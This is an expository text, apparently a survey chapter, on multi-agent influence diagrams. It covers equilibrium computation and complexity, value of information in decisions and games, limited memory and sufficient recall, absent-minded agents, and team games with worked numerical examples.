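Blum and colleagues tested the method on games in which every decision belonged to one group, so dividing the game would not help. In one game, up to 21 agents in a chain each chose among three options with random payoffs. In the other, up to nine landowners planned to build a house or a store, received an unreliable report of a neighbour's plan, and could then change their minds for a penalty. With nine landowners, the game tree has about 67 million endpoints. The new method solved these games, whereas Gambit and the tree-based version of the method could handle only smaller ones. The algorithm follows the changing equilibrium in discrete steps, so small errors build up. Occasionally it strayed from the correct path and cycled, and had to restart with new bonuses.

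To keep the path well defined, the algorithm gives every sequence a small minimum probability, which was 0.0001 in the experiments. Its results are therefore close to trembling-hand perfect equilibria. One run may find several equilibria, but there is no easy way to know whether others remain. Blum and colleagues prove that deciding whether a MAID has more than one equilibrium is NP-hard, even when every node has only a few parents.

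### How hard the basic questions are

Fox and colleagues study MAIDs in which each agent's policy has a separate decision rule for each decision. They ask whether an agent has a policy that earns more than a given amount against fixed opponents, whether a given policy profile is an equilibrium, and whether an equilibrium exists.

Finding a good response is difficult because the number of policies to search may be huge, and computing the payoff of even one policy requires inference in a Bayesian network. In general, the problem is as hard as any that requires guessing a solution and then solving a PP-complete problem to check it.

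An agent can compute a best response quickly if the graph has small treewidth and the agent has few decisions, with few variables observed at each. Small treewidth makes inference fast, but on its own it leaves a search over the agent's strategies, and the problem is NP-complete. Having few decisions and observations makes that search manageable, though inference may still be slow if the treewidth is large. The hiring game easily meets both conditions. Its treewidth is 3, because its largest cluster contains the worker's payoff and that node's three parents, and each agent makes one decision after one observation.

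Perfect recall makes the second condition hard to satisfy in a long game. Suppose an agent makes ten yes-or-no decisions, sees a new yes-or-no fact before each, and remembers everything. At the last decision it knows ten facts and nine earlier choices, which gives 2¹⁹ = 524,288 possible contexts. An agent that forgot some of this would have fewer contexts to consider, but it might then have to optimise several rules together, like the student who forgot about enrolling.

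Checking an equilibrium is hard for a related reason. A single profitable change shows that a profile is not an equilibrium, but confirming that it is one requires showing that no agent has a profitable change. Fox and colleagues show that this remains hard even when the treewidth is small. It can also be hard in games with no chance events.

An equilibrium always exists if every agent has perfect recall, or the weaker property of sufficient recall. Without either condition, an equilibrium may not exist, and deciding whether one does is NEXPTIME-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm can do it. However, the hardness results for the other two questions would not rule out fast algorithms if P turned out to equal NP and PP.

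These are worst cases, and a game with an acyclic relevance graph can be much easier. Fox and colleagues show that one can find an equilibrium in deterministic rules for such a game in polynomial time if the agents also observe only a few variables at each decision and can compute best responses in polynomial time.

### Best responses by mixed-integer programming

Finding a best response is a single-agent problem, so methods for single-agent influence diagrams apply directly. Several recent methods translate the diagram into a mixed-integer linear programme, which maximises a weighted sum under linear constraints, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. Commercial solvers for such programmes are highly developed.

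The translation uses a variable for each option in each decision context, equal to 1 if the policy chooses that option and 0 otherwise. Hankimaa, Herrala and colleagues (2023) improved a formulation that also has a variable for every complete course of events, and added a heuristic that gives the solver a good starting policy (*Solving influence diagrams via efficient mixed-integer programming formulations and heuristics*). The number of courses of events still grows exponentially with the number of nodes.

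Before the solver starts, Terho, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) average over everything the agent never observes, so their formulation needs only one variable for each combination of decisions and observed values. Suppose hard workers study with probability 0.9 and lazy workers with probability 0.3, and the employer wants a best response. There are eight courses of events but only four combinations of Degree and Hire. Hiring graduates contributes 0.45 × 4 − 0.15 × 6 = 0.9 to the employer's expected payoff, hiring non-graduates contributes 0.05 × 4 − 0.35 × 6 = −1.9, and rejecting either contributes 0. The solver only has to pick the better option in each context, so the best policy is to hire only graduates.

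The difference is much greater in a larger problem. Terho and colleagues tested their formulation on a turbine inspection and maintenance problem with two decisions and nine chance nodes. When each chance node has six possible values, the problem has about 91 million courses of events but only about 70,000 combinations of decisions and observed values. The new formulation solved all 50 random versions in about 19 minutes on average. Hankimaa and colleagues' formulation ran out of memory with only three values per node. A third formulation, based on clusters of variables, solved only 10 of 50 versions with four values per node within the time and memory limits.

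The new formulation still grows exponentially with the number of observed variables. In a problem about whether to drill for oil, it found the best policy with seven geological tests to choose from but ran out of memory at eight. The cluster-based formulation also works very well for problems that repeat the same structure over time, which the new one was not mainly designed for.

A major advantage of the method for finding best responses in a MAID is that it doesn't need perfect recall. It optimises all of an agent's rules together, so it would find that the forgetful student should both enrol and sit the exam. It can also impose a budget, or maximise the average payoff in the worst few per cent of cases instead of the overall average.

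Running the programme once for each agent would show whether a policy profile is an equilibrium, provided no agent is so absent-minded that randomising could help it. Repeated best responses are not enough to find an equilibrium. For example, the robot and the movie star would switch restaurants forever if they kept responding to each other in turn.

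## When an extra observation helps, does nothing or does harm

The value of information measures how much an agent's expected payoff changes when it gets one more information link. In a diagram with one decision-maker, the value of observing X at decision D is

(highest expected payoff with the link X → D) − (highest expected payoff without it).

*A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt, 2022) credits the definition of value of information to a 1966 paper by Ronald Howard. *Efficient Value of Information Computation* also calls it the value of clairvoyance.

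Fixing the worker's policy turns the hiring game into a single-agent decision problem for the employer. Suppose hard workers study with probability 0.9 and lazy workers with probability 0.3. An employer who cannot see education does best by rejecting everybody, which gives 0. An employer who can see it hires only graduates and gets 0.9, so the link from education to the hiring decision is worth 0.9. If lazy workers instead study with probability 0.7, the link is worth nothing, because the employer rejects everybody with or without it.

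For a single decision-maker, the value of observing X is never negative. Any rule available without the link is still available with it, because the agent can ignore X. The agent therefore has at least as many rules to choose from, and the best of them is at least as good as before. This argument assumes that the agent picks the best rule and that everything else in the diagram stays the same.

The value of several observations together can differ from the sum of their separate values. Suppose lazy workers study with probability 0.7 and a teacher's reference is favourable for 80% of hard workers and 40% of lazy ones. Seeing only the degree is worth 0 to the employer and seeing only the reference is worth 0.4, but seeing both is worth 0.6, because the employer can then hire only the graduates with favourable references.

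Sometimes the graph alone shows which of two observations is worth more. *A Graph-Theoretic Analysis of Information Value* (Poh, 2013) ranks chance variables using only their positions in the diagram. For example, for an employer who sees nothing else, a reference that depends only on temperament can never be worth more than seeing temperament itself, which is worth 2.

### Which links can have value

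If the agent makes only one decision, D, a link from X to D can have positive value exactly when two conditions hold:

1. A path of arrows leads from D to one of the agent's utility nodes.
2. An open path connects X to such a utility node, given D and everything else the agent observes there.

Carey, Lee and Evans (2024) review the proofs in *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems*. If either condition fails, the link has no value, whatever the probabilities and payoffs. The criterion is complete because, when both conditions hold, the link has positive value in at least one decision problem with the same graph. The link may still have no value in a particular problem, as when observing education doesn't help the employer.

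In the simplest example, an agent earns 1 for calling a coin toss correctly. Seeing the coin before making the call raises the expected payoff from 0.5 to 1. If the payoff depended only on the call, seeing the coin would not help.

The second condition also identifies observations that are useful only in combination. Suppose someone tosses two fair coins, and the agent earns 1 for correctly naming the side the first coin shows. The agent can't see the first coin but knows whether the two match. Seeing the second coin then raises the agent's expected reward from 0.5 to 1, although by itself it gives no information about the first. Whether the coins match is a collider between them, so observing it opens the path.

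With several decisions, one pass of the test is not enough. Suppose an employer sees the colour of an applicant's shoes when drawing up a shortlist and again when hiring, and the colour affects nothing else. The first pass shows that the colour is useless at the hiring stage. At the shortlisting stage a path remains open, because the later hiring rule might depend on the colour. Removing the link from the colour to the hiring decision also removes that path, so a second pass can delete the link to the shortlisting decision.

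Nilsson and Lauritzen proposed this repeated deletion in 2000 and proved that it removes only worthless links. The order of deletion doesn't affect the result. Van Merwijk and colleagues proved the converse for soluble diagrams, that any surviving link from a chance node to a decision can have positive value. A diagram is soluble if the agent's decisions can be ordered so that the best rule at each doesn't depend on the rules used earlier. Every diagram with perfect recall is soluble.

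The hard part of the proof is building, for every surviving link, a problem in which the link matters. Rewarding the agent only for matching a coin may fail, because the agent can often do the matching at a later decision. The later decision therefore needs a task of its own. In a small example, the agent sees whether a coin shows 1 or 2, then picks one of two hidden bits to look at. At its last decision, it sees the coin again, along with the number and value of the bit it picked. It then names a number and a value. It scores 1 if the bit with that number has that value, and another 1 if the number matches the coin.

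An agent who sees the coin before picking a bit always earns 2. Without that first look, it picks the matching bit half the time and also earns 2. When the bit doesn't match, its best plan is to name the coin's number and guess the bit, which earns 1.5 on average. Its expected payoff without the first look is therefore 1.75, so the first look raises the expected payoff by 0.25 even though the agent sees the coin later in both cases.

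The theorem doesn't cover links from the agent's own earlier decisions, which concern the value of memory, or diagrams that aren't soluble. In one insoluble diagram, an agent sees how a coin landed, writes a note and forgets everything, then reads the note and says how the coin landed. The best way to read the note depends on the rule for writing it, and vice versa. Carey and colleagues show that reading the note is worth 0.5, whereas the earlier criteria were inconclusive in this case.

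They generalise this example. Every link in a diagram can have positive value if three conditions hold. First, every decision can affect the payoff. Second, every observation adds information about the payoff beyond what the other observations at the same decision provide. Third, an open path connects each observation to the payoff, conditional on all the other decisions and observations in the diagram. (If the observation is an earlier decision, the conditioning excludes anything the agent saw only when making that decision.) An earlier choice that the agent made without seeing anything fails the third condition, because the agent can plan it in advance and doesn't need to look it up.

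This result covers many but not all diagrams that aren't soluble. Lee and Bareinboim had published a more powerful test for worthless links in 2020, and Carey and colleagues leave open whether that test finds all such links.

### Information that agents in a game can ignore

With several agents, an observation's usefulness can depend on whether other agents respond to it. Milch and Koller call an observation ignorable at a decision if, for any probabilities, payoffs and policies, some optimal decision rule ignores it. The same graphical test applies. An observation is ignorable exactly when no open path connects it to any payoff that the decision can affect, given the decision and the agent's other observations.

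Deleting ignorable links makes a game easier to solve, but the solution must still be valid in the original game. Milch and Koller call a deletion safe if every equilibrium of the reduced game is also an equilibrium of the original. They prove that deleting ignorable links one decision at a time is safe if each agent has sufficient recall, also called solubility.

This procedure can miss links that are safe to delete together. Suppose the robot and the movie star can both see which restaurant has the prettier sign, though neither cares about signs. Neither can ignore the sign, because the other might choose by it. But if neither looks at the sign, neither gains by starting to look. Milch and Koller therefore begin with no information links and add back only those an agent would have a use for.

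In a version of the road example, each owner sees every building to the north. On a road with 34 plots, the southernmost owners would each have 3³³ decision contexts, about 5.6 × 10¹⁵. Deleting ignorable links doesn't reduce this number, because each owner wants to predict the choice of a neighbour across the road, who might respond to distant buildings. Starting with no links instead leaves each owner with at most three observations, and so at most 27 contexts.

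Without sufficient recall, the procedure can leave out a useful observation. Suppose the star still wants to avoid the robot, but must choose again a week later, prefers to return to the same restaurant, and has forgotten which one it was. The star also privately knows which restaurant sponsored the winning youth baseball team. Using this fact at only one of the two decisions gains nothing, so the procedure leaves it out. Using it at both would let the star choose the same restaurant each time while remaining unpredictable to the robot.

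Even a safe deletion can lose good equilibria. Suppose the star now wants only the better food, and the robot, which still wants only to eat where the star eats, knows which restaurant serves it. The star can see where the robot goes. Both do well if the robot goes to the better restaurant and the star follows. But a robot that expects the star to follow is equally happy at any restaurant, so its knowledge of the food counts as ignorable. If that observation is deleted, the star can't learn anything about the food from the robot's choice, and the equilibrium that both prefer disappears. The observation is valuable to the star even though it has no value to the robot, given the star's policy.

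### When seeing more makes an agent worse off

In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each chooses whether to swerve. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 3. If both swerve, each gets 2, and if both go straight, each gets 0.

When the drivers choose simultaneously, the game has one symmetric equilibrium, in which each swerves with probability 1/2. The expected payoff is then 1/2 × 2 + 1/2 × 1 = 1.5 for swerving and 1/2 × 3 = 1.5 for going straight. The game also has two asymmetric equilibria, in which one driver always goes straight and the other always swerves.

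Suppose an information link is added, so that the second driver sees the first one's move, and both know this. The second driver's best response is to swerve if the first goes straight and to go straight if the first swerves. The first driver anticipates this and goes straight, so the second swerves. In this subgame-perfect equilibrium the second driver gets 1.

| Equilibrium without the link | Second driver's payoff without the link | With the link | Change |
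|---|---|---|---|
| Each swerves half the time | 1.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| First goes straight, second swerves | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| First swerves, second goes straight | 3 | 1 | −2 |

The second driver can still ignore what they see, but this doesn't help. A rule of always going straight would earn the second driver 3 if the first driver believed it, but once the first driver has gone straight, following the rule would cause a crash. Information can hurt here because the link changes the first driver's policy, which the argument that information can't hurt treats as fixed.

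Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues (2015), in *Value of information in noncooperative games*, identify this reaction as one of two complications that games introduce. The other is that there may be several equilibria before and after the change, so the value of a link depends on which two one compares. In their example from economics, two firms choose how much to produce. If one firm sees the other's output before choosing its own, the first to move produces more than it otherwise would, so the second has to produce less and earns less.

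### Secret and open observations

The loss in chicken depends on the first driver knowing about the observation. Suppose the second driver secretly sees the first driver's move, while the first still swerves half the time. The second then gets 3 when the first swerves and 1 when the first goes straight, an average of 2. That is 0.5 more than in the symmetric equilibrium, whereas observing the move openly leaves the second driver 0.5 worse off than in that equilibrium.

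A MAID directly represents only the open look, because its links are common knowledge among the agents. To value a secret look, one solves the diagram without the link, fixes the first driver's policy, and finds the second driver's best response with the link added.

A chance node can represent a second driver who sees the first driver's move with probability q. Suppose the first driver knows q but not whether the second has seen the move. If q is less than 1/3, an equilibrium remains in which the first driver swerves half the time and the second gets 1.5 + q/2. With q = 1/5, for example, a second driver who sees nothing swerves a quarter of the time, which leaves the first driver indifferent between swerving and going straight, and the second driver's overall payoff is 1.6. If q is above 1/3, the first driver always does better by going straight, and the second gets 1. An occasional look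 can therefore help the second driver even when the first knows how likely it is.

In the hiring game, the employer can gain from seeing education only if workers know that it will. If the employer can't see education, nobody studies and it rejects everybody, which gives it 0. Adding the link from Degree to Hire gives the employer 2 in the equilibrium where hard workers study and 0 in the one where nobody does, so seeing the degree is worth 2 or 0. Looking secretly would be worth nothing, because workers who don't expect the employer to look wouldn't study, so it would find no graduates.

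Information about the environment can also do harm when everyone gets it. Bertschinger and colleagues adapt Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes everybody's journey longer. In their example, 4,000 commuters each drive to work by one of two routes. Each route has a stretch that always takes 45 minutes and another that takes one minute for every hundred cars on it. When traffic splits evenly, the drive takes everyone 65 minutes. A new four-minute road joins the two congested stretches, but it is open on only 10% of days.

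If nobody knows whether the road is open, trying it isn't worth the risk, and the journey takes 65 minutes. If everybody knows, they all use the road when it is open, and the journey then takes 40 + 4 + 40 = 84 minutes. This raises the average over all days to 66.9 minutes. If only one commuter knew, that commuter would gain, because the journey over the new road would take only about 44 minutes with nobody else using it.

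### Payoff per unit of information

A link is either present or absent, but real observations vary in how noisy they are. David Blackwell proved that adding noise to an observation can never raise a single decision-maker's best expected payoff. This result ranks two observations only if one is equivalent to a noisier copy of the other.

An observation can be more informative by a common measure and still be less useful for a decision. Suppose an employer can use one of two tests and sees nothing else about applicants. A strict test passes half of hard workers and no lazy ones, while a lenient test passes all hard workers and 45% of lazy ones. Mutual information measures how much seeing one variable reduces uncertainty about another on average. The lenient test gives about 0.35 bits about temperament and the strict one about 0.31. But hiring those who pass gives the employer an average payoff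 of 1 with the strict test and only 0.65 with the lenient one, because the strict test avoids the costly mistake of hiring lazy workers.

Bertschinger and colleagues study such trade-offs for small changes. Let θ be the list of error rates in an observation, V(θ) an agent's expected payoff in equilibrium, and f(θ) the amount of information. For a small change in the direction δθ, the differential value of information is

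⟨∇V, δθ⟩ / ⟨∇f, δθ⟩,

the change in payoff per unit change in information. It is negative if one rises while the other falls. Because a game may have several equilibria, the calculation follows one of them as θ changes. To make payoffs vary smoothly, the paper uses quantal response equilibria, in which agents choose better options more often but not always.

Its first theorem shows that, when both gradients are non-zero, some direction has negative value if and only if ∇V and ∇f point in different directions. With two or more error rates, the gradients rarely align exactly, so nearly every game has changes that increase information but lower a given agent's payoff. The same is true of single-agent problems. This doesn't contradict Blackwell, because such a change does more than remove noise from the old observation.

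Because the theorem lets one choose any direction of change, it doesn't show that an agent would be better off with no information, or that a particular improvement to a test would do harm. The paper suggests asking which changes are possible in practice and how many of them have negative value.

Another theorem shows that if some small change would raise every agent's payoff, then some change does so while reducing information, unless ∇f is a weighted sum of the agents' payoff gradients with no negative weights. In a game where the payoffs always sum to the same constant, no change can benefit every agent.

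The paper applies this to a leader and a follower who each choose between L and R:

| | Follower plays L | Follower plays R |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays L | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| Leader plays R | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

In one game, a leader and a follower each choose L or R. If they move simultaneously, both play R and get 4. If the follower sees the leader's move perfectly, both play L, and the follower gets only 2. Kyle Bagwell showed that, in equilibria where both players use deterministic rules, the slightest noise in the follower's observation removes the leader's advantage. A follower who is certain of the leader's policy treats any contrary signal as an error, so the leader may as well play R.

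Bertschinger and colleagues got more complicated results when they let the agents make occasional mistakes and varied the two error rates separately. They measured information by the channel's capacity, the most it could transmit. In the equilibrium that most favours the leader, there was always some small change that reduced capacity and benefited both agents, but no such change existed in a neighbouring equilibrium of the same game.

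### The most that information could be worth

All these values depend on the payoffs, which an analyst may not know. Berker, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *What You Earn from What You Learn*, instead ask how much extra information could be worth under any payoffs. They study one decision-maker in a decision tree, where extra information splits information sets. Their value of information is a ratio:

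the largest value, over all non-negative payoffs v, of V_more(v) / V_less(v),

where V_more and V_less are the best expected payoffs with and without the extra information.

Their main theorem turns this into a graph-colouring problem. The theorem assumes that no information set occurs twice in one course of events.

1. Fix a deterministic strategy that uses the extra information, and draw a node for every outcome it can reach.
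2. Join two outcomes if reaching them requires different choices at positions that the agent couldn't tell apart without the extra information. No single strategy without that information can reach both.
3. Give each outcome a non-negative weight, so that the weights in any group with no joined pair sum to at most 1. The largest possible total weight is the graph's fractional chromatic number.
4. Repeat this for every strategy that uses the extra information. The largest number found is the value of information.

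The weights act as payoffs, after adjusting for the probabilities of chance events. An agent using the informed strategy collects all of them, while an agent using an uninformed strategy can collect only those in a group where no two members are joined.

In one example, a buyer doesn't know whether a used car is good or a lemon. An inspection lets the buyer buy a good car and decline a lemon. Without it, these two outcomes require different choices at the same information set, so they are joined. Each can have weight 1, for a total of 2, so the inspection can at most double the buyer's expected payoff, whatever the payoffs are.

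An employer deciding whether to hire an applicant faces a problem with the same structure if it can learn the applicant's temperament. The ratio of the best expected payoff with the information to the best without it requires non-negative payoffs, so we add 6 to each of the employer's payoffs. The best expected payoff is then 8 with the information and 6 without it, a ratio of 4/3. Under the original payoffs, these values are 2 and 0, so the ratio is undefined. The bound of 2 on the ratio is useful when payoffs have a natural zero, but the rest of the theory uses the difference between the two values, which doesn't need one.

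The value of perfect information, which lets the agent distinguish every position, is always a whole number if the agent has perfect recall. Deciding whether this value reaches a given threshold is NP-complete, but an algorithm can compute it in polynomial time if no information set exceeds a fixed size. Running time here is relative to the size of the tree, which may be exponentially larger than an influence diagram of the same problem. The value of restoring forgotten information is harder still to compute, because the threshold question is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, a class widely believed to be larger than NP.

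The hardness results carry over to games, since a problem with one decision-maker is a special case of a game, but the colouring theorem does not. With several players, the ratio can fall below 1, as it does for the second driver in chicken. Berker and colleagues leave open the question of when this happens.

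## Memory, teams and shared randomness

In a MAID, the modeller has to draw an agent's memory as arrows. Perfect recall requires an ordering D₁, D₂, …, Dₘ of the agent's decisions in which each decision has arrows from all the earlier ones and from everything the agent observed when making them.

The number of these arrows grows quickly. *Representing and Solving Decision Problems with Limited Information* (Lauritzen and Nilsson, 2001) gives the example of a breeder who keeps a pig for four months and then sells it. In each of the first three months a vet tests the pig for a disease, and the breeder then decides whether to pay for an injection.

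| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrows into the decision, with full records | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Decision contexts, with full records | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Arrows into the decision, seeing only the current test | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Decision contexts, seeing only the current test | 2 | 2 | 2 |

With n decisions and one new observation before each, perfect recall requires n² arrows. If the vet came every week for 15 weeks, the diagram would need 225 arrows, compared with 15 if the breeder saw only the current test.

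### Limited-memory influence diagrams

In a limited-memory influence diagram (LIMID), a term from Lauritzen and Nilsson, the decision-maker remembers only what the arrows show. A MAID follows the same convention. Khaled and Hansen (2013), in *Solving Limited-Memory Influence Diagrams Using Branch-and-Bound Search*, describe the benefit as a trade-off between how good a strategy is and how hard it is to find.

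The breeder loses very little income by not keeping records. A healthy pig sells for 1,000 Danish kroner and a sick one for 300, and an injection costs 100. The test detects 80% of sick pigs and wrongly flags 10% of healthy ones. With full records, the best policy is to skip month 1, inject in month 2 if both tests so far were positive, and inject in month 3 if the latest test or both earlier ones were positive. This earns 729 kroner on average. If the breeder sees only the current test, the best policy is to skip month 1 and then inject after any positive test, which earns 727 on average. The breeder has 2⁴² (about 4.4 trillion) deterministic policies to choose from with full records and 64 without them.

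Mauá, de Campos and Zaffalon, in *Solving Limited Memory Influence Diagrams* (2011), show that finding the best strategy with limited memory is NP-complete even for very simple diagrams. Lauritzen and Nilsson use an approximate method, single policy updating, which replaces one rule at a time with the best rule given the others and stops when a full round brings no gain. A breeder who injects at random earns 644. Improving the rule for month 3 raises this to 667, then improving month 2 raises it to 690 and month 1 to 727. A second round changes nothing.

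The method can get stuck on a bad pair of rules, such as "don't enrol" and "skip the exam" for the student who has forgotten whether they enrolled. To check how much a better strategy could gain, Lauritzen and Nilsson add arrows that show the breeder the pig's true health in the previous month. This version is easy to solve exactly, and its best strategy earns 732 kroner. Extra information can't hurt a single decision-maker, so no strategy without records can beat 727 by more than 5.

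If the diagram is soluble, updating each decision rule once, from the last decision to the first, finds the best strategy, provided the starting rules give every option a positive probability. Nilsson and Lauritzen, in *Evaluating Influence Diagrams using LIMIDs* (2000), use this to solve ordinary influence diagrams after adding their memory arrows. Solubility matters to users of standard software. Terho and colleagues note that GeNIe assumes perfect recall, and that Hugin's default method may miss the best strategy in some limited-memory diagrams.

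### Sufficient recall

An agent has sufficient recall (also called solubility) if the arrows between its own decision rules in the mechanised graph form no cycle. Perfect recall guarantees sufficient recall, but an agent can also have sufficient recall after forgetting a great deal.

For example, the consumer who divides spending between two periods sees in the second period how much money is left but has forgotten how much they spent. The consumer lacks perfect recall but still has sufficient recall, because only the money left matters for the second decision. Benthall and Lujan also consider a consumer who gets used to a standard of living, so that high spending in the first period makes any given spending in the second less satisfying. Unless this consumer observes what they are used to as well as the money left, the best rule for the second period may depend on the rule for the first,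 and the two rules can form a cycle.

If every agent has sufficient recall, the game has a Nash equilibrium in which each agent chooses a separate rule for each decision. To prove this, we can assign each decision to a separate player with the agent's payoffs and require every player to give each option at least a small probability. By Nash's theorem, this modified game has an equilibrium, where changing any one rule brings no gain. Because sufficient recall rules out circular dependence among an agent's rules, changing several of them together brings no gain either. Letting the small probabilities shrink to zero gives an equilibrium of the original game.

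A stronger condition, sufficient information, guarantees an equilibrium in deterministic rules. Fox and colleagues say that a game meets it if the decision rules of all the agents together form no cycle. In their example, a self-driving taxi knows whether it has met its quota of journeys and decides whether to offer Alice a discount. Alice sees the price but not the taxi's journey count. The count doesn't affect her payoff, so she can decide without knowing the taxi's rule. The hiring game doesn't meet the condition because its two rules form a cycle.

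### Forgetting what one did and forgetting whether one acted

Designers sometimes make software forget on purpose. In *Imperfect-Recall Games*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2024) mention a driving assistant that must judge a driver's skill but may not store information about the driver. They also note that the first programs to beat top humans at no-limit Texas hold'em planned with simplified models of the game, which dropped unimportant details of the past to leave more computing power for a detailed model of the present.

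Fox and colleagues distinguish two kinds of imperfect recall. A forgetful agent knows which decision it now faces but doesn't remember an earlier observation or the outcome of an earlier decision. An absent-minded agent doesn't know whether it has already made a decision, so it can't tell the earlier decision from the later one and has to use the same rule at both. The ordinary diagram can look identical in the two cases, but in the mechanised graph a forgetful agent has a separate rule node for each decision, while an absent-minded agent has one rule node with arrows into both decisions.

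The standard example of absent-mindedness comes from the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein. A highway has two exits that look the same, and a driver who reaches one cannot remember whether she has already passed the other. Leaving at the first exit is worth 0, leaving at the second is worth 4, and driving on past both is worth 1.

A fixed plan makes her do the same thing at both exits, so she gets 0 if she always leaves and 1 if she never does. If she instead leaves with probability p whenever she comes to an exit, her expected payoff is

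4p(1 − p) + (1 − p)² = 1 + 2p − 3p².

This is highest at p = 1/3, where it equals 4/3. Randomising helps because it is the only way she can act differently at two exits that look the same. Tossing a coin once before setting out would not help, because it would only choose between a plan worth 0 and a plan worth 1.

The driver might reconsider when she reaches an exit. Tewolde and colleagues compare what she should then expect under two decision theories. Under evidential decision theory, choosing differently now is evidence that she chooses the same way at the other exit, so a change applies to both. Under causal decision theory, it affects only the exit in front of her. If she had planned always to leave, she should expect a payoff of 1 from switching to "continue" under the evidential theory, but 4 under the causal theory, since she would still leave at the next exit.

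At p = 1/3, she has no reason to change under either theory. Under the evidential theory, this is because 1/3 is the best probability to use at both exits. The causal calculation weights each exit by the chance that she reaches it, which is 1 for the first and 2/3 for the second. Leaving scores 1 × 0 + 2/3 × 4 = 8/3. Continuing is worth 1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1 = 2 at the first exit and 1 at the second, so it also scores 1 × 2 + 2/3 × 1 = 8/3. Tewolde and colleagues show that an optimal plan always passes both tests, though in some problems a bad plan passes them too.

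### A game with no equilibrium in separate rules

In matching pennies, Alice and Bob each choose heads or tails. Alice wins 1 from Bob if their choices match, and Bob wins 1 from Alice if they differ. In Fox and colleagues' version, Bob must submit his choice in advance and confirm it on the day of the game, after he has forgotten it. If his two choices disagree, he forfeits and loses 1.

This game has no equilibrium in which Bob uses separate rules for his two decisions. If Alice always showed the same side, Bob would choose the other side twice, and Alice would then switch. Alice must therefore randomise, which she has reason to do only if both sides give her the same expected payoff, so Bob must be as likely to choose heads twice as tails twice. If p and q are his probabilities of choosing heads the first and second time, then pq = (1 − p)(1 − q), so q = 1 − p.

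His choices then agree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 1/2. He forfeits at least half the time and wins half of the remaining games, so his expected payoff is at most −1/2. But he could get at least 0 by choosing, both times, a side that Alice shows no more than half the time, so he always has a reason to change his policy.

Nash's existence proof fails here because it requires any mixture of best responses to be a best response. If Alice tosses a fair coin, "heads twice" and "tails twice" each give Bob 0. Tossing a fair coin at each decision gives him −1/2, because his two choices then sometimes differ, which never happens under either plan.

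If Bob has to reveal his rules first, the most he can secure is −1/2. If Alice has to reveal hers first, she can hold him to 0 but no lower. Tewolde and colleagues show that a game with directly opposed interests has an equilibrium exactly when these two values are equal, so this game has none.

Bob can restore the equilibrium by tossing a coin once, at the start, and choosing heads twice or tails twice according to the result. If Alice also tosses a coin, each has an expected payoff of 0 and neither can gain by changing policy. Bob is now using a mixed policy, a probability distribution over deterministic policies. In the diagram, it appears as an extra decision node for Bob. The options at this node are his deterministic policies, and arrows run from it to both of his original decisions. Every MAID has an equilibrium in mixed policies.

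Whether this is a fair solution depends on why Bob forgets, since he still has to know on game day how the coin landed. Tewolde and colleagues exclude mixed policies from their analysis because using them would imply a form of memory. Mixed policies also take more numbers to describe. For the pig breeder without records, six probabilities specify all the separate rules, but a mixed policy needs 63.

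An agent with perfect recall doesn't need mixed policies, because separate rules can produce the same results, as a theorem by Harold Kuhn shows. A forgetful agent loses nothing by using mixed policies and can gain from them, as Bob does. An absent-minded agent may do worse with them than with separate rules. The highway driver, for example, gets at most 1 from any mixed policy.

### A team as one forgetful agent

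Lauritzen and Nilsson noted that limited memory also describes a team whose members cannot tell each other everything. When one member acts without knowing what another has seen, the team behaves like a person who has forgotten something they once saw. If a member doesn't know whether a teammate has acted, the team is absent-minded.

In *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation*, Carminati, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make this correspondence exact for two opposed teams. They replace each team with one imaginary coordinator who makes all of its decisions, each time with only the information of the member who would have acted. Conversely, any game between two forgetful players becomes a game between two teams if a different team member acts at each information set. They assume that everyone knows how many moves have passed, which rules out absent-mindedness.

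The coordinator can also move a team out of a bad Nash equilibrium, because it can change two teammates' choices at once. Without it, both may keep to a bad plan because neither gains by changing alone, just as the forgetful student may neither enrol nor sit the exam.

In one of their examples (names added), a coin lands heads or tails and only Ann sees it. She publicly announces "heads" or "tails", truthfully or not. Her teammate Ben and their opponent Carl then guess how the coin landed. The team scores 1 if Ben is right and Carl is wrong, and −1 otherwise. The imaginary coordinator knows the result when making the announcement but has forgotten it by the time Ben guesses.

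If Ann and Ben randomise separately, Carl can learn anything from the announcement that Ben can. The best they can guarantee is a one-in-four chance of winning, which gives an expected score of −1/2. Suppose instead that they secretly toss a second coin before the game and agree that Ann will tell the truth if it lands heads and lie if it lands tails. Ben then always knows the answer, while Carl learns nothing and guesses wrong half the time. The team's expected score rises to 0, even though they still can't communicate privately during the game.

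To solve such games, Carminati and colleagues have the coordinator issue an instruction that covers everything a member might privately know, such as "announce the truth, whatever it is", rather than choose a single action for that member. The coordinator never needs the private facts, so it never forgets them. The result is an ordinary game with perfect recall, but it can be enormous. A small poker game between two teams of two grows from 7,801 positions to about 578 million. Merging positions in which the coordinator faces the same possibilities leaves two graphs with about 140,000 edges in total.

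### How hard forgetting makes a game

With perfect recall, one can solve a game between two opposed players in time polynomial in the size of its tree. Without it, the same questions fall into much harder classes, and allowing each side to randomise once at the start makes some of them easier:

| Question about a game tree without perfect recall | Complexity |
|---|---|
| Can a single player reach a given payoff? | NP-complete |
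| Can one of two opposed players guarantee a given payoff, if both use separate rules? | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Can one of two opposed players guarantee a given payoff, if both may use mixed policies? | Δ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Does an equilibrium in separate rules exist? | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

The results for guaranteed payoffs are from Carminati and colleagues, and the last is from Tewolde and colleagues. All of them allow a tiny error in the payoffs, but the result for mixed policies also holds exactly. Δ₂ᵖ contains the problems that a computer could solve in polynomial time if it could get instant answers to NP problems. It lies inside Σ₂ᵖ, and most researchers think it is smaller. Time is measured here against the size of the tree, so these results are not directly comparable with those for MAIDs in an earlier section.

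Tewolde and colleagues prove that it is hard to decide whether an equilibrium exists by attaching a game like Bob's, which has none, to a second game in which it is hard to work out what a player can secure. The combined game has an equilibrium only if one player has good reason to avoid the part without one, and this depends on what a player can secure in the second game.

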